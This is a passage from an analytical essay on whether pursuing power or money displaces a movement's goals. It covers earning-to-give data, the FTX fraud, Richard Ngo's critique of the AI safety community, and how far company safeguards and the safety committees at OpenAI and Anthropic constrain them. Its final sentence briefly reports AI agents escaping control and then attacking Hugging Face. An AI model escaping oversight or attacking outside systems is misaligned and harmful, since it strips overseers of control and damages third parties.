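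The average donation per pledger hasn't fallen over time, because a small group of very wealthy members has increased its giving. A movement can therefore keep most of its money even after losing most of its members' commitment, though it then depends on the purposes of a few people.

These figures are weaker evidence of goal displacement than they seem. Someone who stops giving may have had children, lost a job, or moved to low-paid work at a charity. More importantly, most pledgers donate every year, so they haven't deferred their purpose. Many of them still stop giving, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to save for thirty years and then give everything at once, but nobody has published similar figures for such savers. Tax records that followed both pledgers and savers would help. Among people who had stopped giving, the records would distinguish those who moved to jobs they liked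 better from those who stayed in jobs they had taken only to fund donations.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to earn to give. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, introduced him to the idea in 2012, while Bankman-Fried was a student. Bankman-Fried worked at a trading firm and gave away about half his salary, then founded a trading company, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. His charitable FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and had given out or invested about $130 million by the end of June. FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, much of which had gone to Alameda. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

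After the collapse, he agreed with a reporter that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, though he later claimed to have meant something narrower. This supports the view that he never held the purpose firmly. His early donations count against that view, since he was not yet famous when he made them and could have kept the money.

His attitude to risk suggests that his purpose possibly never changed. In March 2022, an interviewer asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and he was willing to take it repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten in a row raise it by about 22%, but the chance of surviving all ten is only about 0.12%. Someone who values every extra dollar for charity equally, however many there already are, can reason this way and lose everything while still devoted to charity.

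A sincere donor could therefore have taken reckless risks, but taking customers' money was fraud whatever Bankman-Fried wanted it for. The case is good evidence that people who gather power for a cause can do great harm in the process, but much weaker evidence that gathering power changed what he wanted. Private messages from before 2019 would be more useful on that question than anything he said after his arrest, particularly if they show what he thought of rules that kept him from making a profit.

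### Ngo's argument about the safety movement

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, extended the worry to the whole AI safety community. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. Its members raise money, take jobs in government and at AI companies, and try to shape laws. Ngo stressed that this doesn't make them selfish or power-hungry. He was concerned that people defend themselves against anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever the reason, so a movement that does so can provoke opposition that defeats it. He wanted the community to focus more on being competent and earning the public's trust.

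Some readers found it odd that Ngo hadn't discussed his own employer, which was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and might benefit if the safety movement had less influence. He answered that people already expect companies to seek power and take it into account. Other readers thought advice to be cooperative could easily turn into advice to stop campaigning for policies that would reduce the danger.

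The critics seem right that the companies matter more, because they hold far more power. But this doesn't refute Ngo, since a movement can provoke a backlash even if its opponents are more deserving of one. His argument is also about how gathering power affects other people rather than the movement's own purpose, so it could be correct even if no member lost sight of the goal.

Some members have given up influence or money when keeping it conflicted with the goal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy and he kept the shares. A count of how often the movement's organizations turn down funding or access, and why, would be a better guide to how the whole movement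 behaves than one person's sacrifice.

### How far the safeguards have bound anyone

The companies have dropped or weakened several promises they could change without outside permission. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. OpenAI replaced its profit cap after investors made their money conditional on removing it, although regulators still had to accept the new structure. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised further updates before any model reached a critical level of danger. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then rated a model critical for its hacking ability without having made the promised update.

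Anthropic has another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. It is stronger than a policy because the executives can't cancel it by themselves. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so it protects the company's purpose better against a few impatient investors than against many who agree with each other.

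Outsiders with legal power have made more of a difference. The two attorneys general stopped OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control, though Musk's lawsuit failed to restore that control to its earlier form. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's certificate of incorporation to state that, on safety matters, directors may consider only the mission. The certificate is harder to change than a policy on a website.

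Legal control still has to work in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence, testifying at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. He didn't make clear how long the delays were or what prompted them.

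The Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, but by the autumn of 2026 nine of its 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, who wrote *The strategy-stealing assumption* and was appointed on 9 September. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the safety committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff to oversee the company. It also couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face.
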